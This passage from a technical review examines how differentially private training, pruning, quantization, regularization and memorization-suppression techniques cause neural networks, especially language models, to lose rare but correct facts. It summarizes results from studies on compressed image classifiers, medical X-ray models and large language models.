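The private models wrote false statements in place of what they had failed to learn, and often repeated the same ones. Ramesh and colleagues found that private training spread the models' probability over more possible next tokens. On new topics it also changed which tokens ranked highest, so a wrong continuation could rank above the right one. Perplexity, a standard measure of how well a model predicts text, did not reveal the problem. On many science topics, the private model had better perplexity than the ordinary one but made more factual mistakes.

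None of these comparisons separates common facts from rare ones. Ramesh and colleagues separated them by inventing facts of the form "the capital of X is Y" about fictional places, so that no model could already know them. They trained GPT-2 on these facts for 15 passes, with each fact appearing 1, 3, 7, 15, 30 or 60 times per pass. The clipping limit was 1, and the noise multiplier ranged from 0 to 1.

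- Without privacy, the pretrained model learned facts that appeared once per pass.
- At an epsilon of 1,311, it needed several repetitions per pass. The paper gives the number as 30 in one place and 7 in another.
- At an epsilon of 30, it needed 60.
- At an epsilon of 13 or 6, it learned nothing, even from facts that appeared 60 times per pass, or 900 times in all.

GPT-2 trained from random weights did worse. It needed 30 repetitions per pass at an epsilon of 1,311 and learned no facts at any stricter setting.

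This is the most direct measurement of how private training affects a language model's learning of rare facts, and the effect is much stronger than the theory requires. Under the guarantee at an epsilon of 13, a model could still learn almost any fact from one record. Clipping and noise cause the failure to learn, as they did with the 8s.

The thresholds would change in a larger experiment. This one had only five facts at each frequency, or 580 statements per pass. Berrada and colleagues give a rule of thumb that epsilon is proportional to B√T/(σN), where B is the batch size, T the number of steps, σ the noise multiplier and N the number of training examples. A developer with millions of documents could therefore reach the same epsilon with much less noise relative to each fact. VaultGemma, which had a far larger training set, learned many facts at an epsilon of 2.

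Fictional capitals may also be easier to learn than rare safety rules. The model starts with no strong prior about the capital of an invented country, so a weak signal can be enough to teach it, while the paraquat rule has to outweigh thousands of contrary records. Ramesh and colleagues did not test exceptions of this kind, and none of their experiments used patient records.

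## Experiments with pruning and other compression

Developers compress models only so that they can run on phones, hospital workstations or cheaper servers, but compression can also make a model lose rare cases. Developers usually check a compressed model by its average accuracy, which may barely change when this happens.

### How pruning chooses weights

Magnitude pruning removes the weights closest to zero. To reach 90 percent sparsity, a program ranks a network's weights by absolute value and sets the smallest 90 percent to zero.

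Gradient-based pruning estimates how much each weight matters to the loss, the measure of error that training reduces. SNIP, a common version, gives a weight θ the score

score = |θ × ∂L/∂θ|

where L is the average loss over a batch of training examples, and ∂L/∂θ is the rate at which L changes as the weight changes. SNIP removes the weights with the lowest scores. A related method, GraSP, uses second derivatives to keep the weights that best allow the pruned network to go on learning.

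Weights that serve few examples tend to score low whether a pruning method ranks weights by magnitude or by their effect on average loss. Suppose one weight helps only with the paraquat record in a set of 10,000. Only that record pushes the weight away from zero, while weight decay pulls it back at every step, so it will probably stay small enough for magnitude pruning to remove. If removing it would raise the loss on the paraquat record by 1, the average loss would rise by only 0.0001. Another weight might change the loss on every record by 0.01, which gives it a score 100 times as high even though no single answer depends on it much. Real networks spread each example over many weights, so the effect is less clear-cut.

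Some developers retrain a network after pruning it. This gives the network a chance to relearn lost cases with the weights it has left.

### Stable averages and changed answers

Hooker and two groups of colleagues studied which answers compression changes. In the first study, *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* (2019), Hooker, Courville and colleagues trained 30 networks at each level of compression. For each test image, they compared each group's most common answer with that of 30 uncompressed networks. The table shows their results for ImageNet's 1,000 classes and 50,000 test images. A class counts as affected if its accuracy changed significantly more or less than the average.

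| Compression | Average accuracy | Classes affected | Images with a changed answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | – | – |
| 30% of weights pruned | 76.5% | 68 | 1,819 |
| 50% pruned | 75.9% | 170 | 2,193 |
| 70% pruned | 75.0% | 372 | 3,073 |
| 90% pruned | 72.6% | 637 | 5,136 |
| Weights stored in 16 bits | 76.7% | 58 | 2,019 |
| Weights stored in 8 bits (fixed-point) | 76.5% | 119 | 2,093 |

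Some of these changes are due to chance. Storing weights in 16 bits instead of 32 barely alters a network, yet the answers changed for about 2,000 images, probably because any two groups of 30 networks differ a little. The 58 affected classes are also close to the 50 that a 5 percent significance test would flag by chance. Heavy pruning caused far more changes than chance would explain. It also concentrated the damage, because the classes that did worse than average lost far more accuracy than the other affected classes gained.

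Quantization, which uses fewer bits per weight, did less damage than pruning for the space it saved. Going from 32 bits to 8 makes a network three-quarters smaller and affected 119 classes, while pruning 70 percent of the weights saves no more space and affected 372.

Hooker and colleagues then asked 85 people to examine 1,230 images without telling them which ones the networks classified differently after pruning. The label was wrong or inadequate for 20 percent of these changed images and 9 percent of the others. The changed images were also more likely to require a fine distinction, such as between two kinds of crab (44 percent against 9 percent). Pruning therefore affected both poorly labeled images and difficult images with correct labels, and most of the changed images had adequate labels. But the unpruned networks classified only about 40 percent of the changed images correctly, so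 pruning often replaced an answer that was already wrong.

ImageNet's classes are similar in size, so these results provide little evidence about rare classes. In *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models*, Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues (2020) studied rarity more directly by training networks to recognize blond hair in CelebA's celebrity photographs. Blond women made up 14 percent of the training images and blond men 0.85 percent. Pruning 95 percent of the weights reduced average accuracy only from 94.7 to 93.4 percent.

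The paper stresses that false positives rose by 50 percent for men and 6 percent for women, and connects this to the shortage of blond men. However, a false positive in this task is a man without blond hair whom the network labels as blond, and such men are common in the data. Mistakes on blond men are false negatives. By the paper's figures, the false negative rate rose from about 63 to 68 percent for men and from 19 to 27 percent for women. The ​increase was smaller for blond men, the rarer group, perhaps because the unpruned networks already mislabeled most of them. The results by age fit the paper's conclusion better, since the total error rate rose by 49 percent for older men and only 8 percent for younger men, who are the larger group.

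### Small groups and wrong labels

Tran, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Pruning has a disparate impact on model accuracy*, give a mathematical reason why small groups can lose more. They show that pruning raises a group's loss by at most about

‖g‖ × d + ½ × λ × d²

where d is the distance that pruning moves the weights, g is the group's average gradient before pruning, and λ measures how sharply the group's loss can curve. When training settles, the pushes from all the examples cancel out. If 9,900 examples from one group balance 100 from another, the average push from the small group must be 99 times as strong. Its gradient is then 99 times as long, so its loss can rise much faster when pruning moves the weights.

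This is an upper limit, so we can use it to identify groups at risk but not to predict how much they will lose. The first term is also of little use for a network that has fitted every training example almost perfectly, because all its gradients are close to zero. In an experiment on photographs of faces, Tran and colleagues found that heavy pruning left accuracy steady for an ethnic group with 42 percent of the images but sharply reduced it for one with 7 percent.

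Losing hard examples can help if many of them are errors. In *Pruning's Effect on Generalization Through the Lens of Training and Regularization*, Jin, Carbin and colleagues (2022) randomly mislabeled some images in several datasets, then repeatedly pruned and retrained networks. At the best sparsity, the pruned networks did better on new images than the unpruned ones in 11 of 13 tests and equally well in the other two. The benefit grew with the share of wrong labels. The pruned networks fitted mainly the right labels, while the unpruned ones fitted right and wrong labels almost equally well.

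These errors were the easier kind to resist because many correct examples contradicted them. In CIFAR-10, one of the datasets, each of the ten classes still had roughly 2,000 or more correctly labelled images, much as hundreds of ketoacidosis records contradict a tenfold overdose. The experiment included no rare correct examples that the rest of the data contradicts, so it cannot show whether pruning would spare them.

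On the original data, Jin and colleagues found that moderately pruned networks could instead fit the most influential examples better than ordinary networks did. The extra training seems to be the reason, because networks retrained the same way without pruning did about as well as the pruned ones on new images.

Pruning is also an unreliable way to make a network ignore errors. *Sparse Double Descent* (2022) found that when some labels in the data are wrong, pruning can make overfitting worse at some sparsities before heavier pruning reduces it.

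### Rare diseases in medical images

In *How Does Pruning Impact Long-Tailed Multi-Label Medical Image Classifiers?*, Holste, Jiang and colleagues (2023) applied magnitude pruning to networks that diagnose chest X-rays. They used two datasets, NIH-CXR-LT (112,120 images) and MIMIC-CXR-LT (257,018 images), whose classes ranged from under 100 to over 70,000 training images. They trained 30 networks on each, pruned them without retraining, and measured average precision, which is high when a network ranks images that show a disease above images that do not.

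The first significant drop in overall performance came at a sparsity of 65 percent on the NIH images and 60 percent on the MIMIC images. The networks had more weights than they needed, since more than half were smaller than 0.01. Performance on rare diseases generally declined first. The rank correlation between a disease's frequency and the sparsity at which it had lost a fifth of its average precision was 0.61 on the NIH images and 0.93 on the MIMIC images. Performance on rare diseases had also fallen further by 95 percent sparsity, with a correlation of 0.75 on both sets of images.

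Performance on diseases that often occur in the same patients tended to decline together, even when one was much rarer. Pneumomediastinum, or air in the centre of the chest, is far less common in the data than emphysema, but performance on the two declined more similarly than their frequencies would predict. Sharing features with a common disease may therefore partly protect a rare one.

Holste and colleagues also picked out the 5 percent of NIH test images on which unpruned and 90 percent pruned networks disagreed most. The five rarest classes were 3 to 15 times as common in these images as in the rest. Six radiologists then reviewed 240 images, half of them from this group. They fully agreed with the labels on 55 percent of the high-disagreement images and 57.5 percent of the others. They also rated the high-disagreement images as slightly lower in quality and harder to diagnose (2.5 against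 2.05 on a five-point scale). None of the radiologists' results differed significantly between the two groups, so the study is weak evidence that disagreement after pruning identifies mislabelled X-rays. Holste and colleagues suggest that developers could either give such images more weight in training or treat them as "noisy examples to be ignored".

In September 2026, Khalid, Saleem and colleagues tested whether other pruning methods have the same effect, in *Understanding the Impact of Model Pruning on Long-Tail Forgetting and Explanation Reliability*. They used the NIH X-rays and ISIC-2019, a collection of skin-lesion photographs in eight classes. The rarest class had 88 training images in the X-ray set and 203 in the skin set. They trained ResNet-50 and the smaller DenseNet-121, and tested four pruning methods at sparsities up to 95 percent, running each combination three times.

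| Method | Weights it removes | Training after pruning | Average performance as sparsity rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNIP | Those with least effect on the loss | Yes | Declines most gradually |
| GraSP | Those least useful for further learning | Yes | Drops at once, then declines slowly |
| Magnitude | The smallest | No | Holds up at first, then collapses |
| Random | A random selection | No | Collapses at low sparsity |

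Across all four methods, both networks and both collections, common classes generally tolerated more pruning than rare ones before losing a fifth of their average precision. Rare classes tended to lose more by 95 percent sparsity. Khalid and colleagues describe the correlations as consistently high, although their strength varied by method and some classes did not follow the pattern. SNIP sometimes improved average precision for individual classes at low or moderate sparsity.

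Khalid and colleagues conclude that gradient-guided methods preserve rare classes better. This conclusion is uncertain because, as the table shows, the networks that kept their performance best were also the ones trained on the medical images after pruning. They acknowledge that their comparisons don't separate the effect of this training from the effect of which weights were pruned. Separating the two would require retraining the networks after magnitude and random pruning as well.

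Whether pruning comes before or after training on medical images also affects what "forgetting" means. SNIP and GraSP removed weights from networks that had been trained only on everyday photographs. These networks could not forget rare diseases they had never seen, so their weaker performance on rare classes must come from learning those classes less well later. Khalid and colleagues suggest that networks store common diseases in many redundant ways and rare ones in few, but they did not test this directly. Random pruning fits their explanation, since it harmed rare classes more than common ones even though it does not choose weights by importance.

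Average precision exaggerates the difference between common and rare classes in both medical studies. A network that ranks images at random gets an average precision about equal to the class's share of the images. For the NIH test images in the 2026 study, that is 38 percent for "no finding", the most common class, and 0.3 percent for the rarest. If the unpruned network scored 60 percent on the common class and 10 percent on the rare one, random ranking would lower those scores by 37 percent and 97 percent. Some of the correlation at 95 percent sparsity would therefore appear even if pruning had destroyed the network's ability to recognize every class. The point at which a class first loses a fifth of its score is better evidence, though it has the same problem to a lesser degree.

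The study also examined heat maps showing which parts of an image led to a diagnosis. Changes in the heat maps depended mainly on the pruning method and did not differ consistently between common and rare diseases. With SNIP and GraSP, the highlighted areas kept affecting the network's predictions even as those predictions became less accurate. A doctor therefore could not rely on a sensible-looking heat map to show that a pruned network still recognizes a rare disease.

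### Removing attention heads to reduce copying

In *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*, Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro (2026) used pruning to reduce verbatim memorization. They removed attention heads, the components of a language model that bring information from earlier tokens into the prediction of the next one. They left the weights of three models unchanged and trained on-off switches, one per head, to turn off as many heads as possible without worsening the model's perplexity on a chosen benchmark.

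One test turned off 729 of GPT-2 XL's 1,200 attention heads. Before the change, the model could reproduce the next 32 tokens of 5,540 training passages word for word. Afterwards, it could do so for only 473. Its perplexity on Wikipedia text improved slightly, from 10.1 to 9.2, whereas turning off the same number of heads at random raised it to 147. Across all three models, verbatim memorization fell by 44 to 94 percent.

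Like editing weights by the curvature of the loss, which also reduces copying, this method could remove facts. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro report no results by rarity and acknowledge that their two benchmarks may not reflect factual recall. Good perplexity is little reassurance that the facts remain, as with the private models that Ramesh and colleagues tested.

Distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a larger one, also reduces copying. *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models* (2026) found that distilled models memorized less than half as much text as models fine-tuned in the ordinary way, and generalized better. Those figures do not separate rare facts from common ones either.

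### Recall of rare facts

Studies disagree about how well compressed language models keep facts in general. *The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models* (2023) found that pruning 30 to 40 percent of the weights lowered accuracy by 5 percent on factual questions answered from memory. Models withstood more pruning when the prompt contained the relevant text, so supplying the paraquat guideline could offset some of the damage. *UniComp* (2026) found that knowledge survived better than reasoning. After one kind of pruning, Llama 3.1 8B kept 84 percent of its score on knowledge tests and 40 percent on reasoning tests. But the knowledge tests were multiple choice, so the model only had to recognize the right answer. These averages combine common and rare facts.

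Two later studies separated them and reached opposite conclusions. *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression* (Wu, Semenova and colleagues, 2026) tested three models with 8 or 9 billion parameters under 11 compression methods, using questions grouped by the popularity of their subject. The original models were about 30 percentage points more accurate on popular subjects than on the others, and they were still most accurate on popular subjects after mild compression. But each model usually kept a larger share of its original accuracy on obscure subjects than on popular ones. The difference was small with 4-bit quantization and large with some kinds of pruning.

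Wang and Bagci (2026), in *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order under compression*, found that facts with rarer answers failed earlier in all eight models they damaged. The models had 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, and the seven kinds of damage included two standard pruning methods and one form of quantization. They considered only facts that the undamaged model knew, and counted how often each answer appeared in a public collection of 2.6 trillion tokens. The typical rank correlation between an answer's frequency and the fact's survival was 0.42 for capital cities and 0.38 for science questions. When the model only had to look up a code in the prompt, the code's frequency made almost no difference.

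The two studies define rarity differently. A question about an obscure village can have a common answer, such as "France", which a model may get right by guessing. Wang and Bagci used countries and their capitals to test the frequency of the subject and the answer separately. Among countries mentioned equally often, knowledge of the capital survived compression better if the capital was mentioned more often, while the country's popularity had no consistent effect when capitals were mentioned equally often.

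They also object that Wu and colleagues did not restrict their comparison to facts the original model knew. This objection explains less of the conflict, because Wu and colleagues separately counted losses among answers the original model had right. In one case, a model with 5 percent of its layers removed lost 19 percent of those answers for obscure subjects and 38 to 40 percent for other subjects. The pattern was less consistent on a second set of questions.

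The paraquat rule is more like a rare answer than an obscure subject, because it contradicts the usual instruction. Damaged models also tended to replace a right answer with a more common wrong one. When a model named the wrong capital, that city was mentioned more often than the correct one in 62 to 100 percent of cases, depending on the model. A compressed model asked about paraquat poisoning might similarly answer "give oxygen". This is an extrapolation, because Wang and Bagci did not test medical decisions, and even a little-known capital probably appears in many documents.

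Small models may be especially prone to losing rare knowledge when compressed. In *Saying, Not Knowing*, Singh, Dadwhal and Vedak (2026) tested 27 quantized models on 429 rare English words. At about 2.6 bits per weight, usable models with fewer than 2 billion parameters lost 20 to 67 percent of the definitions they had known, while most usable models above about 3 billion lost little. A common 4-bit format caused no clear loss in any model with at least 1 billion parameters. They also tested eight of the small models on common words. Losses were greater for rare words in all eight, and the difference was significant in six.

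The small models often kept using words they could no longer define. Before quantization, one correctly defined a dirge as a mournful song. Afterward it did not recognize the word, but it still wrote about taking "a dirge through Europe". Perplexity was a poor warning sign of lost definitions. It rose by about 45 percent in two quantized models, but one lost 4 percent of its definitions and the other lost 44 percent.

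### Bias and confidence after compression

General safety tests of compressed models have focused on bias, and they also show that averages can hide changes. Wu and colleagues found that after 3-bit quantization, one model's preference for gender stereotypes rose by about 6 percentage points on questions about men and fell by about 4 points on questions about women, so the overall score hardly moved. *Quantization Undoes Alignment* (2026) recommends checking whether compression leads to biased answers on individual questions that the model previously answered without bias, and whether the model still chooses "unknown" when it should. These bias results are not broken down by how rare a case is in the training data.

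Confidence matters more directly for rare cases, because a model can abstain when its confidence is low. After mild or moderate compression, the models tested by Wu and colleagues typically had confidence scores of 0.4 to 0.6 in answers that had become wrong. Confidence was often somewhat higher for lost facts about popular subjects than for those about obscure ones, though not in every model. Wang and Bagci found that confidence fell more slowly than accuracy, and that no signal they tested could reliably reveal lost knowledge without a set of questions with known answers. A hospital that wanted to know whether compression had removed the paraquat rule would therefore have to test the compressed model with questions about paraquat.

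## Experiments with regularization and with suppressing recall in language models

While pruning usually loses memorized examples by accident, regularization and several newer techniques for language models reduce memorization on purpose. These techniques identify memorized material by signs such as how late a network learns it or how few inputs the network uses it for, but rare correct cases often show the same signs as errors.

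### Networks fit wrong labels late

A network trained on partly wrong labels usually learns the common patterns first and the wrong labels later. Liu, Niles-Weed and colleagues (2020) demonstrated this early-learning effect in *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels*, using CIFAR-10 with 40 percent of the labels randomly changed. The network at first predicted the true class for many of the mislabelled images, but with more training it switched to their wrong labels.

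A network learns the right labels before it memorizes the wrong ones because each example pushes on the weights in proportion to the gap between the network's answer and the recorded label. Suppose that 80 of 100 similar images are labeled correctly and 20 incorrectly, and that an untrained network gives each of two possible answers a probability of 0.5. Every image pushes with a strength of 0.5, for a total of 40 towards the right answer and 10 towards the wrong one. Once the network gives the right answer a probability of 0.8, both groups push with a total strength of 16 (80 × 0.2 and 20 × 0.8). From then on, the network can reduce its error only by using details that distinguish individual images, and it starts to memorize. Liu and colleagues proved that this happens even in a simple linear classifier.

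Early stopping exploits this effect, but the developer has to choose the right moment, and stopping early also cuts short what the network could still learn from correct labels. Early-learning regularization lets training continue but ties the network to its earlier answers:

loss = ordinary loss + λ × average of log(1 − agreement)

The method calculates the agreement for an example by multiplying the network's current probability for each answer by a running average of its past probabilities for that answer, then adding up the products. The agreement is close to 1 when the network is still confident in the answer it gave earlier, which makes the logarithm of one minus the agreement strongly negative and lowers the loss. The number λ sets the weight of this term in the loss. With 40 percent of the labels randomly changed, the method raised accuracy on new images from 81.9 to 89.2 percent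 on CIFAR-10 and from 48.2 to 68.3 percent on CIFAR-100.

### Rare correct labels come late too

A network trained on the imaginary emergency records would first learn to answer "give oxygen" for nearly every patient, including the one with paraquat poisoning. Early stopping could end training at that point.

Early-learning regularization could make the mistake permanent. Suppose the network's current prediction and its running average both give "withhold oxygen" a probability of 5 percent for the paraquat patient. Under Liu and colleagues' formula for the gradient, the ordinary loss pushes towards the recorded answer with a strength of 0.95, and the regularization pushes away from it with a strength of 0.45 × λ. If λ is above about 2.1, training moves the network away from the correct instruction. The calculation is the same for the false carbon monoxide record.

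The CIFAR experiments could not reveal this problem because, as in Jin and colleagues' pruning experiment, many correct labels contradicted the wrong ones.

Kim, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *IOFM*, tested a less balanced case. They took all the CIFAR-10 images from one class and a tenth of those from another, then flipped each label with a probability of 0.3. Early in training, the network consistently fitted the large class first, whether or not the labels were correct. A common rule for finding label errors treats examples with a small early loss as correct, so here it would have marked most images of the small class as mislabelled.

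The test was severe. With 5,000 images in the large class and 500 in the small one, about 1,500 images would have received the small class's label wrongly and only about 350 correctly, so that label would usually have been wrong. Still, the result shows that early learning follows whatever is common, which matches what is correct only when every kind of case has enough correctly labelled examples.

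### The dispute over dropout

Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) reported in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* that regularization can limit memorization with little loss of generalization. With well-tuned dropout, for instance, their networks became worse at fitting random data but generalized just as well on real data. This seems to contradict the theory that accurate models have to memorize.

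Feldman replied that these networks were still memorizing the real data. Almost all of the regularized networks fitted the true training labels nearly perfectly, but none was more than 78 percent accurate on new images. Since the average memorization score equals the gap between the two accuracies, it must have been at least about 0.2. Only two kinds of regularization noticeably lowered training accuracy, to about 97 percent. Those were also the only two for which networks that were less able to fit random labels were clearly less accurate on new images.

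The two findings are compatible. To fit entirely random labels, a network has to memorize nearly all of them, but on the real data it had to memorize only a minority. Dropout can prevent the network from memorizing nearly all the labels and still let it memorize a minority. The experiment therefore does not show that a network could ignore its rare correct examples without losing accuracy. The evidence for Feldman's view is also weak, because it comes from two techniques that both alter the input images, by masking parts of them or adding noise. These changes could reduce accuracy for reasons other than reduced memorization.

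### Confining memorization to chosen neurons

Maini, Mozer and colleagues (2023), in *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?*, found a more direct way to control what a network memorizes. They mislabeled 10 percent of the images in three datasets and trained networks with "example-tied dropout". In this method, part of each layer is active for every image, and each image also has a few extra neurons that switch on only when the network trains on that image. The shared neurons are meant to learn general patterns, and the extra ones to store individual images. After training, the researchers switched off all the extra neurons.

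| Dataset | Correct labels fitted | Wrong labels fitted | Accuracy on new images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 99.9% → 90.8% | 99.3% → 3.1% | 79.3% → 82.7% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 99.9% → 95.8% | 99.6% → 1.4% | 89.5% → 89.6% |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 100% → 99.2% | 100% → 0.1% | 99.0% → 99.3% |

A CIFAR-10 network trained with ordinary dropout still fitted 99.5 percent of the wrong labels, which supports Feldman's view that common forms of regularization leave most memorization in place.

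The percentages understate the loss of correct labels, because there are nine times as many correct labels as wrong ones. On CIFAR-10, switching off the neurons removed about 4,800 wrong labels and 4,100 correct ones. On MNIST, where the digits vary little, it removed about 6,000 wrong labels and only 430 correct ones. Maini and colleagues looked at the supposedly correctly labelled images that the network now got wrong. Most were mislabelled in the original dataset, ambiguous, or so exceptional that the network could only have memorized them.

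Accuracy on new images rose anyway, so removing the errors helped more than losing the unusual images hurt. The balance could be different with fewer errors in the data, and it also depends on the settings. In one set of tests on CIFAR-10, enlarging the shared part from 10 to 60 percent of the neurons raised the share of correct labels that survived from 86.9 to 95.0 percent, and the share of wrong labels that survived from 2.8 to 6.9 percent. About 3,600 more correct labels and 200 more wrong ones survived, though many of the additional correctly labeled images may have been ordinary ones that the small shared part had no room to learn.

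Maini and colleagues also compared how errors and rare correct examples affect training. The mislabelled tenth of the images contributed about as much to the gradient as all the others together. They then repeated the measurement on data without added errors, using the images that were hardest to predict from the other training images. These atypical images had a similarly outsized effect, so a developer cannot tell from a large gradient whether an example is mislabelled or rare but correct.

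### Editing weights by curvature

A language model stores facts and passages of text in the same weights as its general skills. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, tried to separate the two without retraining. They used curvature, which measures how sharply the loss rises when the weights move in a given direction.

A weight direction that stores one passage may have high curvature for that passage and almost none for other text. If its curvature is 1,000 for one passage in a million and zero for the rest, the average is 0.001. A direction that the model uses for grammar might have a curvature of 1 on every passage, so its average is 1,000 times as high. Directions with low average curvature are therefore likely to hold memorized text. The edit removes them in four steps:

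1. Run about 20 million tokens of text through the model. For each weight matrix, record the signals that enter it and the gradients that come back to its output.
2. Find the main directions in which the signals vary and the main directions in which the gradients vary, with the strength of each.
3. Rewrite the matrix as a sum of components, one for each pair of a signal direction and a gradient direction. Multiply the two strengths to estimate the component's average curvature.
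4. Keep the components with the highest curvature until they account for 60 percent of the total, and set the others to zero.

Merullo and colleagues applied this edit to three of the 32 layers of OLMo 2 7B. They gave the model 64 tokens from passages it could recite and checked whether it produced the next 48 exactly. It recited 99.9 percent of these passages before the edit and 3.4 percent afterwards. For famous historical quotations, the figure fell from 99.9 to 16.1 percent. Perplexity on other text rose from 19.0 to 22.8, a moderate loss of general quality.

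The effect on other abilities varied widely:

| Task | Share of the original score that remained |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Factual questions with a source text in the prompt | 93–99% |
| Factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorized text | 3–16% |

In one word problem, the edited model reasoned exactly as before and correctly found groups of 20, 80 and 160 sheep, but then added them up to 220 instead of 260. Merullo and colleagues suggest that arithmetic and factual recall rely on specialized weight directions that few inputs use, even when the model has not memorized the particular problem.

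Accuracy fell most on rarer kinds of facts. It fell by 78 percent relative to the original model on the names of companies' chief executives, but barely changed on countries' largest cities. The ordering by rarity is approximate, because it comes from an older model with different training data. Rarity may be only part of the explanation, since a model can often guess a country's largest city but rarely a chief executive's name.

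These results suggest that the edit would endanger the paraquat rule. A weight direction that mattered only for paraquat would have low average curvature, for the same reason it would get a low score in gradient-based pruning. As with pruning, putting the guideline in the prompt could limit the damage.

Merullo and colleagues also tested the edit on an image classifier trained with 10 percent random labels. The network reproduced 81.6 percent of the wrong labels before the edit and 3.5 percent after it. The share of those images for which it gave the true label rose from 10.5 to 66.5 percent, and accuracy on new images rose from 67.0 to 71.7 percent. Again, the memorized labels were errors that many correct examples contradicted.

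The researchers expect that some of the memorized text could resurface if a developer trained the edited model further, and they do not claim to have erased it.

### Correcting the model as it writes

Other methods leave the weights alone and intervene while the model generates text. Zhang, Shang and Li (2026), in *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens*, look for the tokens at which a model draws on something it has memorized. They compare it with a reference model that has seen less of the text in question:

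signal = log(model's probability of the token) − log(reference model's probability)

In their example, both models can predict the word "is" after "Alice's phone number", so the signal for that word is near zero. Only a model that has seen the number can predict its digits, so the signal for the digits is high. The researchers use high-signal tokens to find a pattern of internal activity that accompanies them and a correction that makes them less likely. During generation, a gate applies the correction whenever the pattern is strong enough.

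The method reduced the share of test passages that Pythia-6.9B reproduced from 89.3 to 7.0 percent, but it also raised perplexity on other text from 19.5 to 29.2, a much larger relative increase than the curvature edit caused.

One would also expect a rare fact to produce a high signal. In some of the Pythia tests, the reference was the same model saved at step 2,000 of its 143,000 training steps. Most of what the model learned after that would raise the signal, whether it was someone's phone number or the insulin dose for treating a poisoned heart. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that an isolated high-signal token can reflect legitimate learning.

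They measured the harm to correct answers with Qwen2.5-7B, which they had fine-tuned on school mathematics problems. They chose 166 new problems that the model had solved without the correction and whose answers shared no long stretch of text with the training answers. The correction made the model fail 21.5 percent of these problems and reduced the share of training answers it reproduced from 99.7 to 53.8 percent.

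A test on medical text had a more extreme result. After fine-tuning on 150 medical documents, each repeated eight times, the model reproduced 91.3 percent of the test passages. The correction cut this to 2.7 percent, but perplexity on a set of comparison documents rose from 1.09 to 20.9. A perplexity as low as 1.09 means that the model could predict nearly every token, which suggests that it had memorized the comparison documents too. Some of the increase may therefore come from losing that memorized text, and the correction may have damaged the model's general command of medical language less than the figures suggest.

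### A budget for departing from a safe model

He, Hayase and colleagues (2026), in *Anchored Decoding*, use two models to reduce copying of copyrighted text. The "risky" one is a capable model trained on all kinds of text. The "safe" one, usually much smaller, has trained only on public-domain and openly licensed text. For each token, the method combines their probabilities:

combined probability ∝ (safe probability)ʷ × (risky probability)¹⁻ʷ

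The method chooses the smallest weight w that keeps the result's Kullback–Leibler divergence from the safe model within a budget. This divergence is a standard measure of how far one probability distribution differs from another. When the two models agree, the method uses little of the budget and leaves the rest for later tokens.

Suppose the risky model has learned the paraquat rule and gives "withhold" a probability of 92 percent, while the safe model gives it 4 percent. Using the risky model's probability would diverge from the safe model by about 2.7 units. If the method allows 0.5 units per token and none are left over from earlier tokens, the combined probability would be about 35 percent. If the two models had given identical probabilities for the previous five tokens, enough allowance would have carried over to use the full 92 percent. But copying 50 tokens that each had the same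 divergence would add up to about 134 units, and the allowance for 50 tokens is only 25. The method can therefore allow an isolated fact while still blocking a long quotation.

A second rule could also suppress rare facts. Before generation starts, the method reduces the budget if the risky model predicts parts of the prompt much better than the safe one does. This is meant to catch prompts such as the first line of a novel, but a question full of specialist terms could also trigger it, because the safe model may predict those terms less well. A reduction of 3 units would use up the allowance for the first six tokens, so the safe model alone would generate them. In a short answer, those tokens could include the instruction about oxygen.

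He and colleagues tested six pairs of models on passages from 16 copyrighted novels. The method closed up to 75 percent of the gap in copying between the risky model and the safe one, while keeping fluency and factual accuracy close to the risky model's. An average like this could hide losses on rare facts, which are more likely to be missing from the safe model and so use more of the budget. Developers could reduce this risk by adding safety rules to the safe model's training text, such as the paraquat rule from the US government's pesticide manual.

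### Changing the training loss

Developers can also change how much a model memorizes during training. Zhang and Emami (2026), in *Memory Dial*, add a second loss to the ordinary one:

loss = (1 − α) × ordinary loss + α × sharpened loss

The sharpened loss increases the differences between the model's scores for possible next tokens before converting the scores into probabilities. Training then continues to raise the correct token's score relative to the others. Setting α to 0 gives ordinary training, and higher values encourage memorization.

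Zhang and Emami trained six models with up to 27 billion parameters, mixing 50 questions from each of five benchmarks into the training data. For the largest model, raising α from 0 to 1 improved accuracy on those questions by about 20 percentage points on average. Accuracy on the other questions hardly changed. Like the results for the benchmark questions in *Hubble*, these results provide little evidence about Feldman's theory.

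Text with rarer words benefited most. The loss on the second half of such passages fell from 36.8 to 29.7 when α rose from 0 to 0.8, compared with a fall from 32.4 to 27.2 for text with common words. Recall of the rarer text was still worse at every setting. Zhang and Emami mention drug doses and safety warnings as cases where exact recall is valuable, but they tested neither. Their method also cannot measure the harm from suppressing recall, because its lowest setting is ordinary training.

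The Goldfish loss does the opposite by leaving out some tokens, for instance one in four, so the model never trains to predict them. The choice depends on the preceding tokens, so every exact copy of a passage has the same tokens left out. In a stretch of 48 tokens, the model would have to guess 12. If it guessed each one correctly 70 percent of the time, it would reproduce the whole stretch only about 1 percent of the time.

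The model could still learn most of what the passage says, but a rare fact may depend on a single token. If the loss skips "withhold" in the paraquat record, the model gets no direct training on the instruction, and further exact copies would not help. A paraphrase probably would, because the loss would skip different tokens. The Goldfish loss should therefore do little harm to facts that appear in several wordings and more to a fact that appears only once.

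### Removing the wording or the fact

A model that predicts each token of a passage correctly 93 percent of the time, independently of the others, will get 48 in a row right only about 3 percent of the time. A small drop in accuracy on each token can therefore almost eliminate exact recitation while leaving the content of the passage largely intact, so a low recitation rate does not show that a model has forgotten a private detail or a dangerous error.

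A method is more likely to spare facts if it responds to long runs of memorized tokens, as the running budget in Anchored Decoding does. Methods that treat each token or weight direction separately can suppress a rare fact as if it were part of a copied passage. The curvature edit does this because it removes weight directions that few inputs use, and the clipping and noise in private training suppress a rare fact along with its wording. Removing attention heads might avoid the problem, but Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro did not test rare facts.

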